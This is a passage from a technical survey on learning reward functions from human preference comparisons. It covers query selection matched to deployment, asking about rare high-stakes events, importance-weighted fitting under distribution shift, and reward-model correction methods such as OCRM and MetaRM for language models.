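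The same could happen with people in a simulator. Suppose a reward has one weight for clearance from any obstacle. In the simulator, participants choose the wider path 10 percentage points more often than they would in the house when the obstacle is a person, and 10 points less often when it is a laptop. If half the queries are about people and half are about laptops, the errors cancel. If 90% are about people, because the house is full of people, participants choose the wider path 8 points too often overall, and the fitted weight is too high.

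### Larger reward models

The three experiments learned at most 15 parameters, and choosing queries by mutual information may work differently with more. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that in simulation, mutual information reached a 10% error in predicted preferences after about 563 queries, compared with 958 for random queries. This advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions rose, and at the highest number tested, mutual information needed more queries than random selection. Nobody knows yet whether equation (10) would scale better.

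Ellis and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work. Equation (10) is hard to apply to them because it needs samples from a belief over all the parameters, and a network has thousands or billions of them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, offer a way to get such samples. They first train a network on a small set of answers, record how its parameters change during training, and extract the 200 directions that capture most of the change. The learner then keeps a bell-shaped belief over only those directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, without retraining on the earlier answers.

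The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, the method predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Zhou and Biyik note that their samples work with any sample-based acquisition function, which includes equation (10). They tested three acquisition functions, including mutual information, and none uses a target distribution.

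In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, predicting preferences more accurately didn't produce better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had chosen the queries. Most of the answers were synthetic, and when crowd workers provided the labels, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the workers, which a belief with a single peak can't represent.

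For language models, some evidence suggests that aiming comparisons at the target helps even without active learning. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained reward models on comparisons drawn from different mixes of responses. It recommends making more of the comparisons between the kinds of responses that the target test has to tell apart. For safety tasks, that meant keeping more mediocre responses, because the test is to distinguish harmful answers from acceptable ones rather than good answers from excellent ones.

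### Real people and new simulated scenes

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), one of some recent methods that involve real people, aims its questions differently, by changing the simulator itself. It samples several plausible weight vectors, computes the best trajectory for each, and looks for the two trajectories whose comparison would reveal most about the weights. An outer search repeats this in different versions of the scene, for example with the objects on a table rearranged or a road changed from asphalt to grass, and keeps the most informative version.

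Twenty-five people answered six queries per task for each of three methods. Tung and colleagues had told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so that the learned rewards could be compared with a known answer. In the table task, the median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.51 for a method that stayed in one scene. In a delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The researchers also ran the learned rewards on physical robots as a demonstration, but they measured accuracy over a grid of feature values, not from the robots' behaviour.

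Changing the scene can supply comparisons that a fixed simulator lacks, such as one that separates speed from tilt. But CRED chooses scenes by mutual information, so it could ask about scenes that never occur in deployment. Tung and colleagues say their framework can use other objectives. Equation (10) would be a natural choice. The outer search would generate scenes, and the real trajectories would determine which ones are worth asking about.

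Merker and colleagues aim questions at the features that a person neglected in earlier teaching. The person first demonstrates the task, and the robot estimates which features they handled carefully, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its beliefs about the second and assumes that the third have weights near zero. It then uses mutual information to choose its questions, which are mostly about the neglected features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by 13% after five queries and by 11% after ten. In a study with 12 people, it also led to significantly more accurate rewards. Telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about significantly improved accuracy too.

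They also tried leaving the belief uncorrected and changing only the acquisition function, so that it measured information about the neglected weights. This learned more slowly than correcting the belief. Equation (10) can have the same problem because it draws both w and w′ from the current belief. If careless demonstrations have led the robot to infer that people don't mind a close pass, the rewards it considers plausible will already agree about every trip past the sofa, so it won't ask about them.

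## Which deployment behaviour should the questions represent?

Ellis and colleagues' method needs trajectories from deployment, but the developer has to supply them before deploying anything. This is circular because the robot's behaviour in the house depends on its policy, which depends on the learned reward, which depends on the questions the developer is trying to choose.

Suppose the developer records 300 trips in the deployment house by an older controller that always takes the hallway. After a few questions, the plausible rewards may agree on how to rank hallway trips, so no further question scores well. But a policy trained on one of these rewards may cut through the nursery, which the recorded trips never enter and where the rewards still disagree.

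A developer who could predict the robot's behaviour would still have to decide what to ask about. The questions could match a typical week in the house, or more of them could cover rare and dangerous moments.

### Asking while the policy changes

The oldest remedy for the circularity is to keep asking questions during training. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method that collected the same number of answers but asked all the questions at the start of training, and it did poorly. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Early clips presumably show a weak player who loses constantly and rarely scores, so the answers contain little information about scoring.

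In the full method, the rate of questions falls in inverse proportion to the time spent training, so there are as many questions between one million and two million steps as between two million and four million. This gives the policy a reasonable reward early and saves some answers for behaviour that appears later. Human contractors worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this sometimes concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations.

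McKinney and colleagues showed that a reward learned this way can still fail when it is used to train a new policy, so the method works best for developers who won't reuse the reward.

### Queries near the current policy

Many later methods also ask for preferences throughout training, but they choose clips from a large store that includes older behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these clips often show behaviour the current policy would rarely produce. The answers may improve the learned reward overall but give the policy little help with its next update.

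Hu and colleagues' main fix is to shrink the store of trajectories from which they select clips. PEBBLE, the method they started from, keeps 100 trajectories and selects clips on which several reward networks disagree. They keep only the latest 10 for most tasks and select clips at random. Their full method, QPA, also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair of clips into shorter pairs to get more training data.

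QPA was tested on nine simulated tasks, with five runs per task. A script provided the preference labels, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. In the table below, SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also generates some labels automatically. The first two rows show returns and the last two show success rates.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
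| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the best average of the three preference methods on each of the nine tasks. Its lead on the drawer task means little because the runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points. The evidence is better for walking and running. On three of those tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only where PEBBLE's queries came from, and the policies improved considerably. Performance fell when they instead drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole store.

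They also give a bound that helps to explain these results. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over what the current policy does, the estimated value of that policy's actions is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where α is the error from estimating long-run values imperfectly. With a discount γ of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the bound. But the bound is only about evaluating the current policy, and improving it means trying actions it doesn't yet take. Small updates with fresh queries in between keep the policy close to behaviour that people have judged. One large update can take it far away.

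### The newest model and the users' prompts

Developers of language models can keep the questions near the current policy by sampling both responses from the newest version of the model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, train the language model on it, then sample new pairs of responses for people to compare. It cites Claude and Llama as examples. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on human feedback in production is rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data, prompts and reward models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of the loop in which each round adds a comparison from the current policy and refits the reward to all comparisons so far.

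*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a loop for chat models in production. Its reward models predicted only about 55–60% of people's choices in later batches of ordinary chat comparisons, and 50–55% in batches from interactive chats. Guessing would get 50% in either case. Training on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch and left accuracy on older ones stable or slightly better. Part of the low accuracy may come from close calls, since two responses from the same good model can be hard to tell apart. But close calls alone wouldn't explain why training on the new batch helped.

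In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why the loop can need far fewer answers. They measure how well the current model covers the target, which is the model that does best under the true reward while staying close to the starting model. The coverage number C is the largest ratio, across all directions in feature space, of how much the responses' features vary under the target to how much they vary under the current model. A large C means the current model rarely produces the contrasts that matter.

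Their analysis covers DPO. If the first batch of answers is large enough, the updated model lands in a region around the target where every model has better coverage. The next batch is then more informative, and the process repeats. To reach an error of ε, the number of answers grows in proportion to

$$C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{with fresh responses}, \qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{with responses from the starting model only.}$$

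With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 against 10 million, ignoring constants. The 10 million figure is for the worst case. The 4,600 figure holds only if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the model class contains the target, and the batches are larger than a threshold set by C. If the reward is misspecified, the theory doesn't guarantee that the loop reaches the correct result.

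Old comparisons are still useful after new ones are collected. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), language models did better when their reward model learned from a mixture of first-round comparisons and newer comparisons between policies than when it learned from either kind alone. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding, since they also kept every old answer and restricted only the new questions.

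Sampling from the newest model keeps the responses up to date, but the target distribution also includes the prompts. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used 1.25 million prompts to train language models on its reward, mostly from public instruction datasets, with a smaller share from real users. A developer who collects new comparisons every week could still have little evidence about what users ask.

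### Where trajectories can come from before deployment

A robot developer can't sample a million trips from the newest policy in somebody's house. There are several substitutes, each with its own bias.

Logs are the easiest source of queries to use. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), the queries come from recorded behaviour, so nobody has to simulate new behaviour or try anything dangerous. In one experiment, the log contained only trips between random points in a maze, but the learner combined pieces of different trips into a policy that circled the maze counter-clockwise. However, a log only records what an earlier system did, so it omits any behaviour that system avoided. It can also make a bad reward look good. On many standard datasets of logged behaviour, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward with zero or another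 constant and got policies about as good as those trained on the true reward.

A baseline controller, such as an existing route planner, can make new trips in the actual house. These trips have the right dynamics, furniture and sensor errors, but they only show how the baseline controller behaves. If it always stays a metre away from people, no recording will show the 30 cm pass that a new policy might choose.

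A person can also operate the robot. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had 20 contractors spend a total of 160 hours moving through a simulated arena where the task was to collect apples. People tend to go straight for the goal, so the researchers told them to explore. The keyboard allowed only a few kinds of movement, so the software randomly varied the size of each movement. Without such corrections, human operators mostly take sensible routes at human speeds, and a trained policy may not behave that way in either respect.

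A small pilot in real homes is the most realistic source, but it contains few trips, and those are probably closely supervised. An event that happens once in 1,000 trips has a 74% chance of never appearing in a 300-trip pilot.

Finally, a developer can train a network on recorded trips to predict what happens next, then use this learned model of the world to simulate new trips. This helps with the circularity because the model can predict what a policy would do before anyone runs it. After each batch of answers, the developer could sample several plausible rewards, plan the best trips for each inside the model, and use those trips as the new target set. However, the model is least reliable where it has little data, and a planner searching for high reward may choose trips that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

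### The case for matching typical behaviour

If all mistakes are about equally serious, most questions should be about what the robot does most often. A hundred answers that fix a common mistake improve more trips than a hundred that fix a rare one. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their policies did worse when some of the questions were about other behaviour.

Typical behaviour is also easier for people to judge. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, show a self-driving query that a standard learner chose for its mutual information. In one clip the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. The learner can use the answer to infer something about the relative weights of crashing and leaving the road, but very little about how this person likes to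 change lanes.

Katz and colleagues therefore sample possible weight vectors and look for two that are both plausible and far apart. They maximise

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2,$$

where μ sets how much the difference counts, and show the person the best trajectory for each of the two. Every clip then shows a car that is trying to drive well by some standard. In their study, 15 people answered 100 such queries each, but nobody answered the unrealistic kind for comparison. The study tested whether an extra learned feature improves predictions, so the case for realism rests on the argument and the example.

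### The case for covering rare behaviour

A learned reward that is accurate on typical behaviour can still be dangerous, because training on it changes which behaviour is typical. Suppose a language model gives a certain response one time in 1,000, and the learned reward overrates that response by 1 but is right about everything else. The average error is 0.001. Training on this reward makes the response more common. If the model ends up giving it half the time, the average error rises to 0.5, which is 500 times as large.

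Song, Swamy and colleagues (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024) use this ratio of new to old probability to define two kinds of coverage. *Global coverage* requires the ratio to stay below some limit for every response and every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while fitting a separate reward model and training on it with a divergence penalty needs only local coverage. But the limit on divergence has to be tight. The model in the example has a divergence of only about 2.8 from its starting point, and Song and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially as the divergence limit loosens.

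Researchers disagree about how much deliberate exploration this requires. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that efficient learning requires actively seeking out informative responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends sampling without an exploration bonus. Kim and colleagues show that even plain sampling from each new model improves coverage. They also design a sampler, computed before training, that spreads comparisons across the features and needs only two rounds. All of this theory concerns average performance and gives no extra weight to a response that would seriously hurt someone.

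Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for dangerous behaviour directly. Their method, ReQueST, trains a model of the world and uses it to invent trajectories for people to label, so the robot never has to carry them out. It searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under the model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. J takes four forms in turn:

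- disagreement between several reward networks, to find behaviour the learner is unsure about
- high predicted reward, to find bad behaviour that the reward overrates
- low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour
- distance from everything already labelled, to add variety.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in deployment. The reward learned with ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Two methods that used queries only about behaviour in the training environment produced rewards that identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

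This task was a sanity check designed to favour hypothetical queries, and simulated users gave the answers. ReQueST could ask about any position in the square, while the other two methods rarely got near the trap. Asking about random positions also worked, though it took more questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to ask about the trap at all, and less from how ReQueST chose its questions.

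The best λ depended on the task. The trap required λ = 0, which drops the realism term. In a car racing game where training and deployment had the same starting conditions, the most realistic queries worked best. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people find strange images hard to label, so unrealistic queries are worth using only when deployment differs a lot from training.

Rahtz and colleagues then tried ReQueST with real people. They used the contractors' recordings to train a model of the arena, which had a cliff edge in one version. Contractors spent ten hours in total watching clips generated by this model and drawing a curve for each to show how good the behaviour was at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random movements, and the next 200 showed behaviour that the current reward function scored as very good or very bad.

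The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning method, and most of those falls happened while the contractors were exploring. When the researchers deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had marked being near the edge as bad, so the reward function could learn about the danger from near misses. For the coffee robot, a clip of a cup passing close above a child might similarly teach the reward function much of what a clip of a burn would.

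CRED covers unusual situations by changing the scene. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tested an early version with ten simulated users, who differed in how much they disliked crossing brick, gravel, sand and grass. After training on one map and its imagined variations, CRED chose routes on three new maps whose reward was on average 0.7% below the best possible, compared with 4.4% for the best alternative. The shortfall was 4.5% when planning for several plausible rewards without changing the map, and 4.8% when changing the map but generating trips in a simpler way, so the gain needed both parts. On real street maps, most methods already found routes close to the best, which left little room for improvement.

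Tung and colleagues assume that the robot knows all the relevant features and that the true weights are the same on every map. Under those assumptions, varied scenes are an efficient way to learn the weights. But CRED does not prioritise scenes where a mistake could injure someone.

### A danger that appears once in 1,000 trips

Suppose that on 999 trips out of 1,000, the coffee robot only chooses between the hallway and the dining room, and the wrong choice lowers the reward by 1. On the remaining trip, a child crawls under the arm, and the robot can freeze or pull back. One of these spills coffee on the child and lowers the reward by 10,000. In both cases, the learner initially assigns each option an equal probability of being better. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, people pick the better route 71% of the time and the better reaction to the child 95%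 of the time.

| Per 1,000 trips | Choice of route | Child under the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Times it happens | 999 | 1 |
| Expected mistakes before asking | 499.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost before asking | 499.5 | 5,000 |
| Mistakes that one answer prevents | 208 | 0.45 |
| Cost that one answer prevents | 208 | 4,500 |

Mistakes about the child account for 91% of the expected harm. A learner that weights queries by frequency still asks about the route, because that prevents over 400 times as many mistakes as asking about the child. If it also weighted queries by stakes, it would ask about the child instead, which prevents over 20 times as much harm.

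A few questions about the child are enough. After one answer, a 5% chance of error remains, with an expected loss of 500. A second answer alone can't help, because if it disagrees with the first, the result is only a tie. Two more answers, however, would cut the expected loss to about 73. After that, even perfect knowledge about the child would save less than a single question about the route.

The developer doesn't need to know the exact frequency either. The first question about the child is worth more than the first question about the route as long as the child appears at least once in about 22,000 trips. A pilot of 300 trips can't establish that, but accident records or common sense might.

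High stakes alone don't make a question useful. If the learner already assigns a 99.9% probability to pulling back being the right action, one contrary answer would lower that to 98%, and the robot would still pull back. When everyone agrees on what the robot should do, a fixed safety rule is simpler than a query.

Accounting for stakes in Ellis and colleagues' method would take two changes. The developer would add simulated trips with a child to the target set, because the recordings probably contain none. The agreement metric would multiply each disagreement by its frequency and by the harm from acting on the wrong reward. But the size of that harm depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. If no query has shown a near miss, every plausible reward may assign near misses no penalty, and the weighted score will not reflect the danger. Someone therefore has to specify, independently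 of the learned rewards, which events could be serious.

Asking more often about danger can also distort the fit when the reward is misspecified, but reweighting the answers can correct for this.

Another option is to wait until the situation occurs before asking about it. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot can ask a person to choose between two actions while it is working. At each step, it estimates how much better its next action would be on average if it had the answer, and asks only if the gain exceeds a threshold. Because the robot is already in the situation, this estimate depends on the stakes but not on how often the situation occurs. In a driving simulation, this method led to better driving with fewer questions than asking at random or whenever the robot was uncertain. It works only if the reward functions the robot considers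 plausible disagree about the situation, and if someone can answer before the robot has to act.

The developer has to reserve some questions in advance for dangers that leave no time to ask when they arise. Hu and colleagues' finding that broader queries hurt performance is weak evidence against this, because their broader queries were random clips of older behaviour and their tasks contained no rare disaster that a well-chosen question could have prevented.

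## Can answers collected under the wrong distribution still be used?

A developer may collect thousands of answers about simulated trajectories before learning what deployment looks like. Those answers are still useful if people compared the kinds of trajectories that deployment will contain, but in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by giving an answer more weight if its comparison will be more common in deployment than in the collected data, and less weight if it will be rarer. It can't correct for kinds of comparisons that are missing from the data.

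### Deriving the weighted loss

Let x be a pair of trajectories and y a person's answer. Let p_S(x) be the pair's probability under the query distribution and p_T(x) its probability under the target distribution. The developer wants a reward R with a low average loss ℓ on the target distribution, but has answers only from the query distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns one average into the other:

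$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell\right]$$

The ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight. The derivation uses the same E[ℓ | x] for both distributions, so it assumes covariate shift. It also requires that p_S(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0, which is called the *support condition*.

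Shimodaira analysed this method in 2000. As Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) explain in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, the weighted fit converges to the best model in the class for the target distribution, even if none is correct. The ordinary fit generally doesn't converge to that model when the class contains no correct one.

In the earlier speed example, the true reward is 4x − x² and the learned reward is linear. Suppose 90% of simulator queries compare speeds 0 and 1 and 10% compare speeds 3 and 4, while in the house the proportions are reversed. The ordinary fit has a slope of +1.83, and the weighted fit has a slope of −1.83. The weighted fit is the best linear reward for the house, but it is still not a good one, because a robot trained on it would stand still.

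If the learner can also use x², the ordinary and weighted fits both converge to the true reward, as the projection theorem implies, and weighting only makes the estimate noisier. Ge and colleagues prove that the ordinary fit needs fewer answers than the weighted one in this well-specified case. They also prove that, under certain worst-case kinds of misspecification, the weighted fit is the best possible up to a constant factor if the weights are bounded.

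### How many answers are left?

Suppose the developer has 1,000 answers from this simulator, 900 about the slow pair and 100 about the fast pair. The slow pair makes up 90% of simulator queries and 10% of comparisons in the house, so each of its answers gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Each answer about the fast pair gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The 100 fast answers now carry 90% of the total weight, and the 900 slow answers carry only 10%.

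The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(900 \times 0.11 + 100 \times 9)^2}{900 \times 0.11^2 + 100 \times 9^2} \approx 123$$

The weighted slope has a standard error of about 0.16, which is what 123 answers from the house would give. A thousand answers from the house would give 0.06.

The formula happens to be accurate here, but Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that it rests on several rough approximations. The formula also doesn't account for what the developer wants to estimate. For example, whatever effective sample size it gives, the developer still has 900 good answers about how people judge the slow pair.

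The effective sample size also depends only on the weights of the data that exist, so it can't detect missing data. Suppose 40% of comparisons in the house involve a hallway that the simulator lacks, and the other 60% have the same mix as the simulator. Every simulator answer then has a weight of 0.6. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though none of the answers involve the hallway. The gap would show up in the average weight, which is 0.6 here but should be close to 1 if the support condition holds.

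### Flattened weights

A developer can reduce the noise by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. This flattens the weights, but the fit no longer converges to the best reward for the house. For the same 1,000 answers:

| λ | Weights (slow, fast) | Effective sample size | Slope with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1,000 | +1.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.58, 1.73 | 800 | +0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.33, 3 | 360 | 0 |
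| 0.75 | 0.19, 5.20 | 176 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.11, 9 | 123 | −1.83 |

With 1,000 answers, full weighting is clearly best, because a standard error of 0.16 is small compared with the bias at any other λ in the table. With ten answers, nine slow and one fast, full weighting is risky because the one fast answer carries 90% of the weight, and 5% of the time the person will pick the faster trip. When that happens, the fitted slope is at least +2.2 and the robot goes as fast as it can.

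Ordinary cross-validation chooses λ poorly because the held-out answers also come from the simulator. The slope of +1.83 correctly predicts 86% of answers in the simulator but only 14% in the house. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore weight the held-out errors as well, and prove that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on the target distribution.

They tested the method by fitting a straight line to a curve, with 150 training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing λ by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Choosing the best possible λ in each repetition would have given 0.069.

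### Correcting a reward model as the policy changes

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies importance weighting to the distribution shift caused by changes in a language model's policy during training. People compare responses from a starting model π¹, a reward function is fitted to their answers, and training on that reward turns π¹ into the current model πⁱ.

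With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the best one in its class for responses from π¹, but training now requires the best one for responses from πⁱ. Under misspecification, the two generally differ once the policy has changed. The fitted reward is then an inconsistent estimate of the required one, and the policy updates computed from it are also inconsistent.

The method, OCRM, reweights the original comparisons. For a prompt s with responses a and b, the weight is

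$$w(s,a,b) = \frac{\pi^i(a \mid s)}{\pi^1(a \mid s)} \times \frac{\pi^i(b \mid s)}{\pi^1(b \mid s)}.$$

If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write a, and half as likely to write b, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The prompt's probability cancels because the prompt distribution stays the same. The probability of the person's answer cancels because, under covariate shift, it stays the same for a given prompt and pair of responses. The support condition holds because these models give every possible response a nonzero probability.

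Theorem 1 bounds the extra loss of the weighted fit R̃ compared with the best reward in the class R\*, both measured on the current policy's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_i(\tilde R) - L_i(R^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

N is the number of comparisons, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity ℜ_N measures how easily the reward class can fit random noise. For reward models with a fixed number of parameters, each limited in size, the bound falls to zero as N grows, whereas the ordinary fit has no such guarantee.

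The difficulty is that W can be very large. Suppose the current model is 1.1 times as likely as the starting model to write each token (a word or part of one) in two 100-token responses. Each response is then about 14,000 times as likely under the current model, and the weight for the pair is about 190 million. The experiments used 278,496 comparisons. With that many comparisons and a δ of 5%, the second term alone exceeds C once W reaches about 200, which makes the bound uninformative.

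### Training in stages

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages:

1. Collect comparisons of responses from the starting model and fit a reward model in the usual way.
2. Train the policy on this reward for 100,000 samples, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that began the stage.
3. Compute new weights for the original comparisons and refit the reward model.
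4. Reset the optimiser and the network that predicts future reward, and return to step 2.

The steps after the first need no new answers. For one small model, the whole procedure took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

The first test used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of only four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best possible after three stages, while standard training stalled.

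The language model experiments covered two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding as a chatbot. A large reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often this reward model preferred each trained model's response to a reference response. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard method for training a language model with a reward model.

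| Task and model | Starting model | DPO | PPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

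The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The 6.9B model used GRPO, a relative of PPO, for the last two columns. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled and judged the summaries instead, OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The gains are large on summaries and small on the chatbot task, but importance weighting may not explain much of them. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the denominator of each weight with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. Since 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, no comparison could gain more than 0.23% in weight. A comparison that had become 10⁴⁰ times less likely would still keep 91% of its weight. The reward model was therefore trained on nearly the same loss as before.

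Other exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Changing the penalty had a larger effect. In a single-run comparison on the summary task, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. PPO with only the new penalty, which lets the policy move further from the starting model at each stage, won 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The rest could come from the weights or from refitting the reward model, and the ablations can't separate the two because no run refits the model with equal weights.

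Collecting new answers about the current policy's responses avoids the problem of extreme weights. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an error bound with a separate term for the mismatch between the responses used to train the reward model and those the current policy produces. New answers can reduce this term, but the paper doesn't derive how many to collect.

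### Adapting the reward model without likelihood ratios

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, start from a symptom of the shift. As training goes on, the reward model gives nearly the same score to different responses from the current policy. Their method, MetaRM, tries to spread those scores out again using unlabelled responses. For k responses to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_k, it measures the spread as

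$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Each training step has two parts. The method first adjusts a temporary copy of the reward model to increase J. It then computes the ordinary loss of this copy on the original labelled comparisons, and uses the resulting gradient to update the real reward model. According to Dou and colleagues, this makes the model learn more from labelled comparisons that also help to separate the new responses.

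MetaRM needs samples from the new policy but not their probabilities. However, J depends on the size of each difference, not its direction, so a reward model that ranks the new responses in reverse order gets the same J as one that ranks them correctly. The model learns which responses are better only from the old answers.

Dou and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy. After each round, people compared the policy's responses to 100 prompts with those of the starting model. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

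| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | | | 69–19 |

The win rate fell in the last round of every task, so repeated adaptation has a limit. The best round beat ordinary PPO 58–18 on harmlessness, 67–5 on helpfulness and 54–27 on summaries. The baselines don't include PPO repeated for several rounds with an unadapted reward model, so some of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

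In a separate test, the researchers adapted the reward model to prompts from a different distribution. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 39–18 on helpfulness and 40–26 on harmlessness, with many ties. Accuracy on the original validation comparisons stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that the reward model still works on the old distribution, but held-out accuracy gives little evidence about a new one. Nobody has compared MetaRM directly with OCRM.

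### When the learner chose the questions

Active learning creates its own distribution shift. Selecting the most informative queries makes unusual trajectories more common among the queries than in the candidate set, so the average loss on the answers collected is a biased estimate of the average loss over that set.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. Suppose the pool contains N queries, the learner will ask M of them, and it chose the m-th with probability q from those remaining. The weight for that answer is

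$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right).$$

A query gets a weight of 1 if every remaining query was equally likely to be chosen. With 1,000 queries in the pool and 50 to ask, the first query gets a weight of 0.14 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform random choice, and 1.95 if it was half as likely.

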